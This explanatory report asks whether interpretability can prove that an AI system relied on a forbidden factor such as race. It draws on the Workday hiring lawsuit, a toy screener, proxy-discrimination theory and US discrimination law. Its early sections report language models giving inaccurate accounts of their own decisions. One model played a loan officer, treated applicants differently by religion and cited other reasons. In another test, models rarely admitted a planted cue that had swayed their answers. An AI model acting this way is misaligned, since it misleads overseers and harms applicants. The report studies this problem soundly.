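# Could interpretability evidence establish that a model relied on a forbidden factor?

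## The problem and a small example

Laws, company policies and plain instructions bar automated systems from basing decisions on certain properties of a person, such as race. This report calls such a property a forbidden factor. A system may use one anyway, with no visible sign. Anyone who suspects this, such as a rejected applicant, a regulator or an engineer testing the system before release, needs a way to show that the factor played a part. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output, might provide that evidence. Researchers measure what the network computes along the way, or change it and see whether the output changes too.

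### A résumé screener and a loan officer

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with software from Workday, and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as plausible that the software could detect Mobley's race from his Morehouse degree (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She allowed his claim of disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged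 no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools evaluate qualifications and that the employers who buy them control who gets rejected, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a report by the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230. In November 2026 the company opposed the plaintiffs' request to sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday points out, among other things, that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. This is one party's argument, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027, but it does identify the difficulty of proving causation. More than three years into the suit, the court has made no finding on whether race entered into anybody's score.

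The second case is an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, played a loan officer. It received two versions of an application with identical finances, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its written reasoning, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern for the rejected version, but creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio for the approved one. Religion was not among the reasons in either text. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its responses gave religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. A factor that changes a decision but does not appear among the stated reasons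 is called an unverbalized factor.

The two cases are more similar than they appear. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymized résumés, listing active membership in a college's alumni network. The college was Howard or Morehouse on some résumés and Georgetown or Emory on others. Several language models favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges, the opposite of the bias Mobley alleges. Karvonen and Marks concede that a college also signals prestige and region. In another test, they searched Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning on the 63 résumés where its decision flipped with the demographic signal, and found no acknowledgment of race or gender.

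### Why not ask the model, or read its code?

The obvious first step is to ask the model why it chose its answer, but its explanation is another output and may not reveal the cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested this by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three models in the main analysis, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked in a separate turn why they had chosen as they did, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8% of items or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. A model produces its explanation through a further computation that starts from the answer already given, and this computation need not draw on whatever caused the answer.

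*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds the practical worry that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision, so the explained decision may not be the one at issue. People have a similar problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgments and rely instead on general beliefs about how such decisions are made.

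Even so, a model's self-report may well be right. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained language models on a decision task and compared the models' reports about their decision process with their actual decisions. Late in training, the correlation reached 0.83 in one model, with no explicit training in self-report. But an outsider can only know that a report is right from other evidence, and the conclusion then depends on that evidence rather than on the report.

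Reading the code doesn't work either. In a conventional screening program, a programmer might have typed a rule that deducts points for certain colleges, and an expert with access to the source could find the line. A neural network has no such line, because its abilities come out of a training process that its developers design. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. The code specifies which numbers to multiply and add, but what happens to a résumé depends on the values of those numbers.

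### The parts of a neural network

A network receives its input as a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on. Units between the input and the output are called hidden. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers that the units compute for one particular input, so they differ from applicant to applicant.

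To find how a model represents a concept such as gender, researchers often look for a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations that tracks the concept, because the concept may not be confined to a single unit. Karvonen and Marks start with the standard method of finding a direction, which is to take the difference between the average activations over inputs about one group and the average over inputs about the other.

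$$\mathbf{d} = \text{mean activations}_{+} - \text{mean activations}_{-}$$

How far a new input's activations extend along **d** then serves as a measure of how strongly the concept is present for that input.

A language model can give the same résumé a yes on one run and a no on the next. The model works on text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In sampling, it draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Testers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to make each decision deterministic.

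The other complication is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The answer can depend on this text, but the text need not contain everything that influenced the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the chain of thought as an output that people can monitor, not as a true account of the model's internal computation.

### Three kinds of evidence

Outcome statistics compare decision rates or scores between groups of real cases. They require records of who applied and what happened, but no access to the model. Judge Lin reasoned this way about Mobley's rejections when she likened them to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants who all shared his protected traits. There could be many cases to compare. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting system received more than 356 million applications in 2024.

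Counterfactual input tests, such as the loan experiment, run the model on inputs that differ only in the suspected factor. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used this design on employers in a study published in 2004, answering help-wanted ads with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or distinctively White names. Gao and colleagues applied it to 14 language models, testing each on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had different names but matched in education, work history, age and gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black-coded names.

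Internal evidence comes from the activations. An analyst can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as race from the activations, to see whether they contain that information. The analyst can also carry out an internal intervention, changing the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes. When Karvonen and Marks moved activations along the race and gender directions to a neutral midpoint, the gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1%. The direction need not represent a forbidden factor itself. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a direction for expertise changed which candidates the models would hire.

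### The toy screener

A real screener is far too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one small enough to see whole. This one has two inputs. Qualification, *q*, is 9, 7 or 5. The group signal, *g*, is 0 for applicants in group A and 1 for applicants in group B, and group membership is the forbidden factor. Two hidden units, *u* and *v*, both copy *g*. The output is

$$\text{score} = q - 1.5u - 0.5g + 0 \cdot v$$

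and a score of 6 or more earns an interview. There is no sampling, so the same applicant always gets the same result.

The group signal reaches the score through *u*, with a weight of −1.5, and directly from the input, with a weight of −0.5. The unit *v* holds the same information as *u* but has a weight of zero in the score. The recipe for a direction also applies to the pair (*u*, *v*). The average activations are (0, 0) for group A and (1, 1) for group B, so the group direction is (1, 1).

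Each group has 100 applicants, with the same mix of qualifications.

| | *q* = 9 (40 applicants) | *q* = 7 (30 applicants) | *q* = 5 (30 applicants) | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | score 9, interview | score 7, interview | score 5, no interview | 70 |
| Group B | score 7, interview | score 5, no interview | score 3, no interview | 40 |

Group A gets 70 interviews and group B gets 40. The toy screener's formula is visible, unlike a commercial screener's, so anyone can compare the results of a method of proof with what the toy screener really does.

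### What "establish" can mean

A model relied on a factor, roughly, if the factor or the model's internal estimate of it causally affected how the model reached its output. Even under this definition, people who ask for proof of reliance may be asking for quite different things.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a screener, or a company deciding whether to buy it, would want to know whether the factor mattered in general, across the cases the model handles. The 3.7-point gap in the loan experiment is evidence of this kind. It describes a tendency over 2,500 applications, and it could exist even if religion made no difference to the great majority of them.

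A factor that affects decisions on average may not have changed a particular one. Mobley's 12:55 a.m. application was for a customer service job at Unum. Proof that the screening software disfavors Black applicants on average would be a reason to suspect that race mattered in the Unum rejection, but it would not show why that application failed. In the toy example, too, every applicant in group B loses two points, but those with *q* = 5 would have missed the cutoff without the deduction.

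What counts as sufficient proof depends on the audience, and a single court can apply more than one standard. On the same complaint, Judge Lin found enough to infer, at that early stage, that Workday's tools caused a disparity, but too little to infer that Workday intended one. Interpretability researchers may apply a different kind of test. Eftekharizadeh would count an internal intervention's effect only to the extent that it exceeds that of a matched control, built by the same procedure but with the identity of the suspected factor scrambled. If the intervention fails this comparison, the factor's role is "not established", though the factor may still work by an untested route.

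## What it means to rely on a factor

Saying that a model "used race" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another. The factor might be associated with the outcome, influence the output as an input, be present in the activations, act through an internal estimate, or enter through a proxy. The toy screener is small enough that we can check for each of these.

### Five relations in the toy screener

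A factor is associated with the outcome if decisions differ between groups, as they do here, with 70 interviews for group A and 40 for group B. But a screener that scored on *q* alone would produce the same figures if only 40 applicants in group B had a qualification of 7 or more, so the gap does not establish how the screener made its decisions.

A factor has influence as an input if changing it in the input, while the other inputs stay fixed, changes the output. Switching *g* from 0 to 1 lowers every score but changes the decision only at *q* = 7.

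A factor is present in the activations if an observer could work it out from the numbers the network computes. An observer could work out *g* perfectly from either *u* or *v*, since both copy it.

A network causally uses an internal estimate of a factor when it computes a quantity that tracks the factor and changing that quantity changes the output. An applicant from group B with *q* = 7 scores 5. Setting only *u* to 0 raises the score to 6.5, which earns an interview, while setting only *v* to 0 leaves the score at 5. The network therefore uses *u* and not *v*. Removing only the direct path from *g* to the score would give this applicant 5.5, still below the cutoff, so that path affects scores in group B but doesn't decide any case by itself.

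A model uses a proxy when a permitted piece of information stands in for the factor. Suppose the developer replaces *g* with a postcode, which happens to be 1 where group B lives and 0 where group A lives. Training could produce the same formula with the postcode in place of *g*. All 200 decisions would stay the same, although the screener would no longer receive anyone's group membership.

A model relied on a factor only if the factor as an input, or the model's internal estimate of it, causally affected how the model reached its output. An association between the factor and the output is not enough, nor is the presence of information about the factor inside the model, because both can occur in a model that doesn't use the factor. Proxy use is harder to classify, since a postcode may affect a score for reasons unrelated to race.

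### A two-part definition of proxy use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, treat a model as a program and look for an intermediate computation, a step partway through, with two properties. Its result must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and it must have a causal influence on the output. They measure the association between the intermediate result *X* and the attribute *Z* as

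$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Z*, and *H*(*X*,*Z*) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one person's intermediate result gives way to that of another person, drawn at random.

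In the toy screener, *u* and *v* both have an association of 1. Replacing an applicant's *u* with that of a randomly drawn person changes the decision only if the applicant has *q* = 7, as 30% do, and the drawn person comes from the other group, which happens half the time. The influence of *u* is therefore 0.15 and that of *v* is zero, so only *u* is a case of proxy use.

The association has to hold in both directions. If only the last digit of a postcode predicts race, a model that uses the other digits does not use a proxy, even though someone could infer race from the full postcode. Without this condition, nearly every model would count as using a proxy, because a large enough set of inputs will usually predict race.

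Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bank that sees applicants' postcodes. If the bank lends only in mostly white postcodes, it uses a proxy for race. If it lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburban, it is not using a proxy for race, even though it could have inferred race from the data. A bank that does use postcodes as a proxy could hide this by making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. For example, it might make offers to interested applicants in mostly white postcodes and uninterested applicants in mostly Black ones. If half of each group is interested, the offer rates are equal and the outcome statistics show no disparity.

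Could a definition do without the intermediate steps and look only at which inputs lead to which outputs? Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable:

- A model uses an attribute if the attribute influences its output as an input.
- Replacing that input with a perfect predictor of it, computed from the other inputs, does not turn use into non-use.
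- Adding an input that has no effect makes no difference to the verdict.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute does not use it.

The conflict arises because something else in the model can cancel the predictor's effect, so that it disappears from the model's overall behavior. They therefore define proxy use by the steps of the program. Some people will find this definition unacceptable because it counts a program that subtracts an estimate of race from a score and adds it back later as using a proxy. Changing one of the two copies would change the output, even though the program treats every applicant exactly as if the estimate were not there.

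To apply the definition to a neural network, an analyst would have to decide which units, directions or combinations of them to test as proxies. The detection algorithm searches the expressions in the program text of models such as decision trees and logistic regression, and it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) addresses part of this problem for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, by letting a proxy consist of fractions of several terms. In its illustration, one term is influential but too loosely tied to the protected attribute, while another is closely tied to it but has too little influence. Adding 70% of the first term to all of the second produces a quantity that passes both thresholds.

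### Capacity, and four meanings of use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy (how well it could recreate the protected attribute) from its use as one. For example, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, point out that an algorithm could probably predict skin color from face photographs, but that not every face-recognition system built on such photographs uses this capacity to anyone's disadvantage.

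The capacity to act as a proxy for a protected attribute is very common among features, and it varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with the protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company markets its hiring software worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which population should be used to judge the feature.

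Use has rival definitions too. Tschantz finds four in earlier work or by generalizing it:

- Potential use: the model receives the proxy, or something the proxy affects, as an input.
- Deterministic influence: changing the proxy changes the output, with the other inputs and any internal randomness fixed.
- Probabilistic influence: changing the proxy changes the probabilities of the outputs, with the other inputs fixed.
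- Total effect: changing the proxy changes those probabilities when everything that depends on the proxy is free to change with it.

They give different verdicts on simple models. In the table, *P* is the proxy and *X* is another input.

| Model | Potential use | Deterministic influence | Probabilistic influence | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is *P* + *X*, and *P* causes *X* to equal −*P* | yes | yes | yes | no |
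| Output is *X*, and *P* causes *X* to equal *P* | yes | no | no | yes |
| Output is *P* or its opposite, depending on a fair coin | yes | yes | no | no |

Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that comes close to the second row. It gives a large weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's college major. Computer science students program during their studies, so their choice of major affects their years of experience. The model therefore uses the major if use is measured by total effect, but barely uses it if use is measured by influence. An auditor of the model would normally want to know about influence, because the link between major and experience lies outside the model. Someone worried about how the model affects women who chose other majors might well prefer the total effect.

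The coin case matters for language models that sample their answers. A factor could determine which of two similar applicants gets a yes on a given run and still leave each applicant's chance of a yes unchanged. A tester could not detect this by repeated sampling, only by changing the input while keeping the random draws the same.

A feature may not be a proxy even if it has the capacity to predict a protected attribute and the model uses it. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle cell anemia from a genetic test. The test result is associated with race and determines the prediction, but there is an obvious medical reason to use it. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz add the requirement that the feature be useful because of its link to the protected attribute. For example, an insurer barred from considering the gene for Huntington's disease might look at membership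 in a patient support group. Membership predicts medical costs because of the gene, so it would count as a proxy.

### Four hard cases

A postcode can carry information about race and about something legitimate, such as the length of a commute. One screening model might use it to compute the distance to the office, and another to estimate race. Changing the postcode would change the score in both models, so this test cannot distinguish them. Examining the intermediate computation could distinguish them if it has recognizable parts. If a model instead computes a single quantity that blends distance and race, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it relied on race, and somebody would have to choose how strongly that quantity must be associated with race to count as reliance.

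Someone also has to decide which proxies are acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to a human judge, and Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt an input whose use has a business justification. Tschantz reviews another approach, which is to retrain the model with race as an input. If the weight on the postcode falls, the postcode was probably standing in for race. This test is unreliable when two features predict equally well. Ridge regression, a way of fitting linear models that spreads weight over overlapping inputs, gives two such features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. An auditor could then conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other, depending on which one the model included first.

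College affiliation is a hard case for the requirement that association hold in both directions. A Morehouse degree is strong evidence of a graduate's race, but race is a poor predictor of who attended Morehouse, since most Black applicants went elsewhere. The association is therefore weak across a whole applicant pool, though it could have been decisive for Derek Mobley. Weerts and colleagues explain that UK courts consider only one direction when deciding whether a criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but not everyone with the characteristic has to be disadvantaged. A Morehouse degree would not meet even that test if some of the college's graduates are not Black. Sometimes attendance is a proxy only in combination with other information. If a school once admitted only boys, attendance and a high enough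 age together identify men, although neither does so alone.

Redundant pathways cause trouble for tests that change one component at a time. Suppose a screener has two hidden units, *a* and *b*, that both copy *g*, and computes

$$\text{score} = q - 2\max(a, b)$$

An applicant from group B with *q* = 7 scores 5. Setting only one of *a* and *b* to 0 doesn't change the score, because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 raises it to 7. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a well-known problem for the idea of a but-for cause, which is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. Switching *g* would show that the screener relied on the group signal, but neither unit was necessary for the lower score. The same can happen with inputs. If a name and a college are each enough to trigger a deduction, changing only the name will make the model look indifferent to race.

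Effects can also cancel on average. Suppose the applicants in the toy example are divided equally between two jobs, with the same mix of qualifications in each. For one job the screener takes two points from everyone in group B, and for the other it adds two. Group A gets 70 interviews as before. Group B gets 20 for the first job and 50 for the second, also 70 in all. Yet 15 applicants in group B lost an interview because of their group, and 15 others gained one. In the model that outputs *P* + *X*, by contrast, the effects cancel within each case, so nobody's result changes. Yeom and colleagues make a similar point about a biased policing model that somebody "repairs" by lowering the risk scores of arbitrarily chosen members of the disadvantaged race until the averages match, which doesn't help the members whose scores stay the same.

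### The objection that race is not a switch

Most of these tests assume that one can change a factor while holding other things fixed. Yale law and sociology professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Yale philosopher Lily Hu argue that this assumption is wrong for race and sex. The title of Kohler-Hausmann (2019), *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to see how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that people can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but argues that the idea of changing race alone misunderstands what race is.

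Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set the argument out in steps, before going on to reject its conclusion:

1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if they get worse treatment and their race causes it.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, which means that one can intervene on it without also intervening on the model's other variables.
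3. Race is a social construction. Names, schools and neighborhoods are part of what it is to belong to a race, so an intervention on race is also an intervention on them.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) defend in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* with an analogy to religion. A causal diagram might show "Catholic" as one variable and Sunday Mass as another. If the two were separable, all Catholics could replace Mass with Saturday services at a temple without changing what it means to be Catholic. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, a relation they call constitutive rather than causal. This holds even though some Catholics never go to Mass, because the practice still helps define their religion.

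Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women more often applied to competitive departments, and the gap disappeared within departments. The usual causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it fixed to isolate any direct effect. They argue that the idea that mathematics is for men is part of the social meaning of sex, so holding the department fixed removes some of what the analyst set out to study.

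Someone can think race is a social construction and still reject the third premise. On what Mossé and colleagues call a "thin" view, society gives race its importance, but only appearance and ancestry determine who belongs to which race, so names and schools are separate from race.

The most common reply is that, whatever the nature of race, a test need only change what the decision-maker perceives. With software, this change can be quite exact. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, distinguish a person's actual attribute from the input that represents it, and intervene only on the input. They note that if a person's race had been different, their spouse, address and job would probably have been different too, whereas an input to a program can be changed by itself. A tester can replace the name on a résumé without changing any other character,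 and an analyst can set *u* to 0 without changing *v*, so modularity holds in both cases.

On this reply, the test shows only that the model responded to a name, and concluding that it responded to race requires an account of what the name stands for. The same text may also mean different things under different names. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) considers a prosecutor who reads the files of a Black and a white arrestee, neither with any prior arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is surprising in the Black arrestee's file and ordinary in the white arrestee's. A language model could likewise interpret a college or a gap in employment differently depending on the name. The measured effect of the name would then include its effect on how the model interprets the rest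 of the résumé, and a test of inputs and outputs would not separate that from the name's other effects.

The tester also has to choose what to hold fixed, which is partly a moral choice. Mossé and colleagues imagine a hiring test with a male and a female actor who match in everything but gender, even in whether they wear makeup and skirts. Critics would say that clothing norms are part of gender, so the clothes should differ too. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that matched-résumé studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but attributes this to a belief most people already hold, independently of the experiment, that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment.

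Mossé and colleagues try to defend race as a cause by treating it as a higher-level description of features such as names and schools, much as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at every shade of red, it makes sense to say that redness causes the pecking. Race would be a cause in the same sense if the different ways of changing it had roughly the same effect. They acknowledge that this condition may not hold, since changing Harvard to Howard on a résumé could have a different effect from changing Greg to Jamal. Testers can try both changes on a model. If only the name matters, "the model relied on racially coded names" is a more accurate finding than "the model relied on race".

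The objection is most damaging to negative results. A positive result still shows that a particular signal changed the output, however race is defined. But a screener that gives Greg and Jamal the same score may still mark down applicants for their college, neighborhood or way of writing. Whether that counts as relying on race depends on which of these features are part of race.

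## What the law requires a claimant to prove

Courts decide discrimination cases by asking whether the claimant has proved each element of a legal claim, without first settling what race is. The elements depend on the statute and on the theory of discrimination. US employment law has two main theories, which call for different evidence about a model.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

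Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Rejected applicants can sue for it under several statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and Section 1981 gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. Under each statute, the claimant must prove that the employer intended to treat people differently because of the protected characteristic, but need not prove hostility.

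A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognized the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them, and so excluded Black workers at a higher rate. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must identify a particular practice and prove that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs as well with less disparity.

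Under the 1991 law, a disparate impact claimant may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This provision seems well suited to neural networks, because the claimant wouldn't have to identify the unit responsible. However, Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so disparate impact claimants are limited to remedies such as back pay and a court order to stop the practice.

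Under both theories, the claimant must meet the ordinary civil standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that their version is more likely than not to be true.

### The McDonnell Douglas steps

Employers rarely announce that they rejected someone because of race, so courts developed a way to prove intent indirectly. It comes from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, applied to return to an aircraft maker that had laid him off. The company turned him down, citing his part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court set out three steps:

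1. The claimant shows that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, and that the employer rejected them and went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for the rejection. It only has to produce evidence of the reason, and the burden of persuading the court stays with the claimant throughout.
3. The claimant shows that the reason is a pretext. A court that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination, but doesn't have to.

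Since *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), courts have had to apply the same standard to claimants from majority groups. This could matter for hiring models, because Gao and colleagues found that the recent ones favor candidates with Black-coded names when they show any gap.

These steps were designed for human decision-makers. "The software gave you a low score" might not satisfy the second step, since the Supreme Court requires the employer's reason to be clear and specific enough for the claimant to challenge. If the model writes out its reasoning, the employer can offer that instead, and the claimant can challenge it by comparing cases. In the loan experiment, the model treated the same debt ratio as disqualifying for one applicant and acceptable for another. A similar result in hiring would be good evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. But several federal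 appeals courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason. An employer could meet that test if a manager read the model's explanation and trusted it, even if the explanation was false.

### But-for cause and motivating factor

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the way to test for one is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The factor doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. If a driver runs a red light and hits a car that turned without signaling, both drivers' mistakes are but-for causes of the crash.

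This resembles a counterfactual input test, and it raises the same problem of deciding what to hold fixed. *Bostock* concerned employers who fired workers for being gay or transgender. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and concluded that an employer who fires only the man does so because of sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as in sex.

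Claimants must show but-for cause under two of the statutes. *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) established this requirement for disparate treatment claims under the ADEA, and *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) established it for Section 1981 claims, where it applies from the complaint onward.

Title VII also offers an easier test, under which a claimant must show that a protected trait was a motivating factor, meaning that it played a part in the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The idea entered the law through *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins had a strong record of winning business for her accounting firm, but the partners put her candidacy for partnership on hold. One of them advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely, and some also complained about how she treated staff. The Supreme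 Court held that once she had shown that her sex was a motivating factor, the firm could escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

Congress changed that rule in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Proof that race or sex was a motivating factor now establishes a violation of Title VII, even if other factors also motivated the decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it is still liable, but the court can't award damages or order it to hire the claimant. The court can declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its conduct, and make it pay the claimant's legal fees.

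### Sixty rejected applicants

The toy screener rejects 60 of the 100 applicants in group B. Without the group signal, the 30 of these with *q* = 7 would have received an interview, and the 30 with *q* = 5 would still have missed the cutoff.

If the groups are racial and a court treats the screener's deduction as the employer's intentional act, the results under each test would be roughly as follows.

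| Claim | 30 applicants with *q* = 7 | 30 applicants with *q* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment, but-for cause (Section 1981) | Succeeds, with damages | Fails |
| Disparate treatment, motivating factor (Title VII) | Succeeds, with damages | Succeeds, but with no damages and no order to hire |
| Disparate impact (Title VII, no intent needed) | Succeeds unless the employer justifies the practice; back pay possible | Can support an order to stop the practice, but no back pay |

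Even the applicants with *q* = 7 lost only an interview, so to recover lost wages they would have to show that the interview might have led to a job. The employer could also contest the motivating-factor claims of those with *q* = 5 by arguing that their qualifications alone were low enough for them to be rejected, so the deduction contributed nothing. The natural reply is that the 1991 Act exists for cases like this, in which a forbidden factor entered a decision that would have been the same without it.

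If the forbidden factor were age instead of race, the 30 with *q* = 5 would have no disparate treatment claim, because the ADEA has no motivating-factor test. Evidence that the screener uses *u* in its scoring could be enough to show a violation under Title VII, but under the ADEA or Section 1981 the analyst would also have to rerun each claimant's own application with the signal removed.

The standard of proof is a further problem for a claimant who has only the totals. Suppose a court knows that the groups are equally qualified, and that group A got 70 interviews and group B got 40. It can infer that 30 of the 60 rejected members of group B would have got an interview without the deduction, but not which 30. Each claimant's chance of being one of them is exactly one half, and the "more likely than not" standard requires more than one half. The claimant needs their own qualification score,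 or a rule that moves the burden of proof. *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) supplies such a rule for government suits, and courts apply it in class actions too. Once the evidence shows that discrimination was the employer's standard practice, the court presumes that each rejected member of the group was a victim unless the employer proves otherwise for that person. Here the employer could do so for the 30 with *q* = 5.

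### Can a model's computation supply the intent?

The table assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether deducting points from group B can count as intentional discrimination when training set the weights and nobody at the company chose the deduction. That question is open to serious argument.

The best case for saying yes is that disparate treatment depends on how the employer treats people and has never required malice. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a utility made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but the Supreme Court still found discrimination against the individual women who paid. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any future children. The Court held that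 a kind motive doesn't make an explicit sex rule neutral. If a manager had written "deduct two points for group B" in a hiring manual, the manager's feelings about group B would not matter. A company that runs every application through a formula with the same deduction is applying the same rule.

Supporters can add that a company may be liable for a prejudiced recruiter even if senior managers didn't know about the prejudice. In July 2024, Judge Lin considered whether Workday could be liable as the agent of the employers who use its software, and she found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one.

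The best reply is that the software, unlike the recruiter, has no intent for the law to attribute to the company. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional challenge to a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of them men. The Supreme Court said that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The federal appeals court that covers California applies a similar rule in employment cases, under which an employer's awareness that a policy has unequal effects is not enough to prove intent. Judge Lin followed that rule when she dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims. Title VII also lets employers defend a disparate impact by showing business necessity, but it doesn't allow that defense for intentional race discrimination. If every association that a network learns counted as intent, employers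 would lose the defense in many of the cases Congress wrote it for.

The argument for intent is strongest when group membership is an input, as in the toy screener, because the employer is then applying a rule that names the group. It is weaker when the model uses a postcode instead. *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) suggests where courts might draw the line. A company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights were due to vest. The Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because pension rights depended on years of service, which are distinct from age. It left open the case of an employer who targets people near their pensions on the assumption that they are old. If an analyst showed that a model estimates race from postcodes and lowers scores based on that estimate, they would have found something like that assumption inside the model. The claimant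 would still have to connect it to a choice by the employer.

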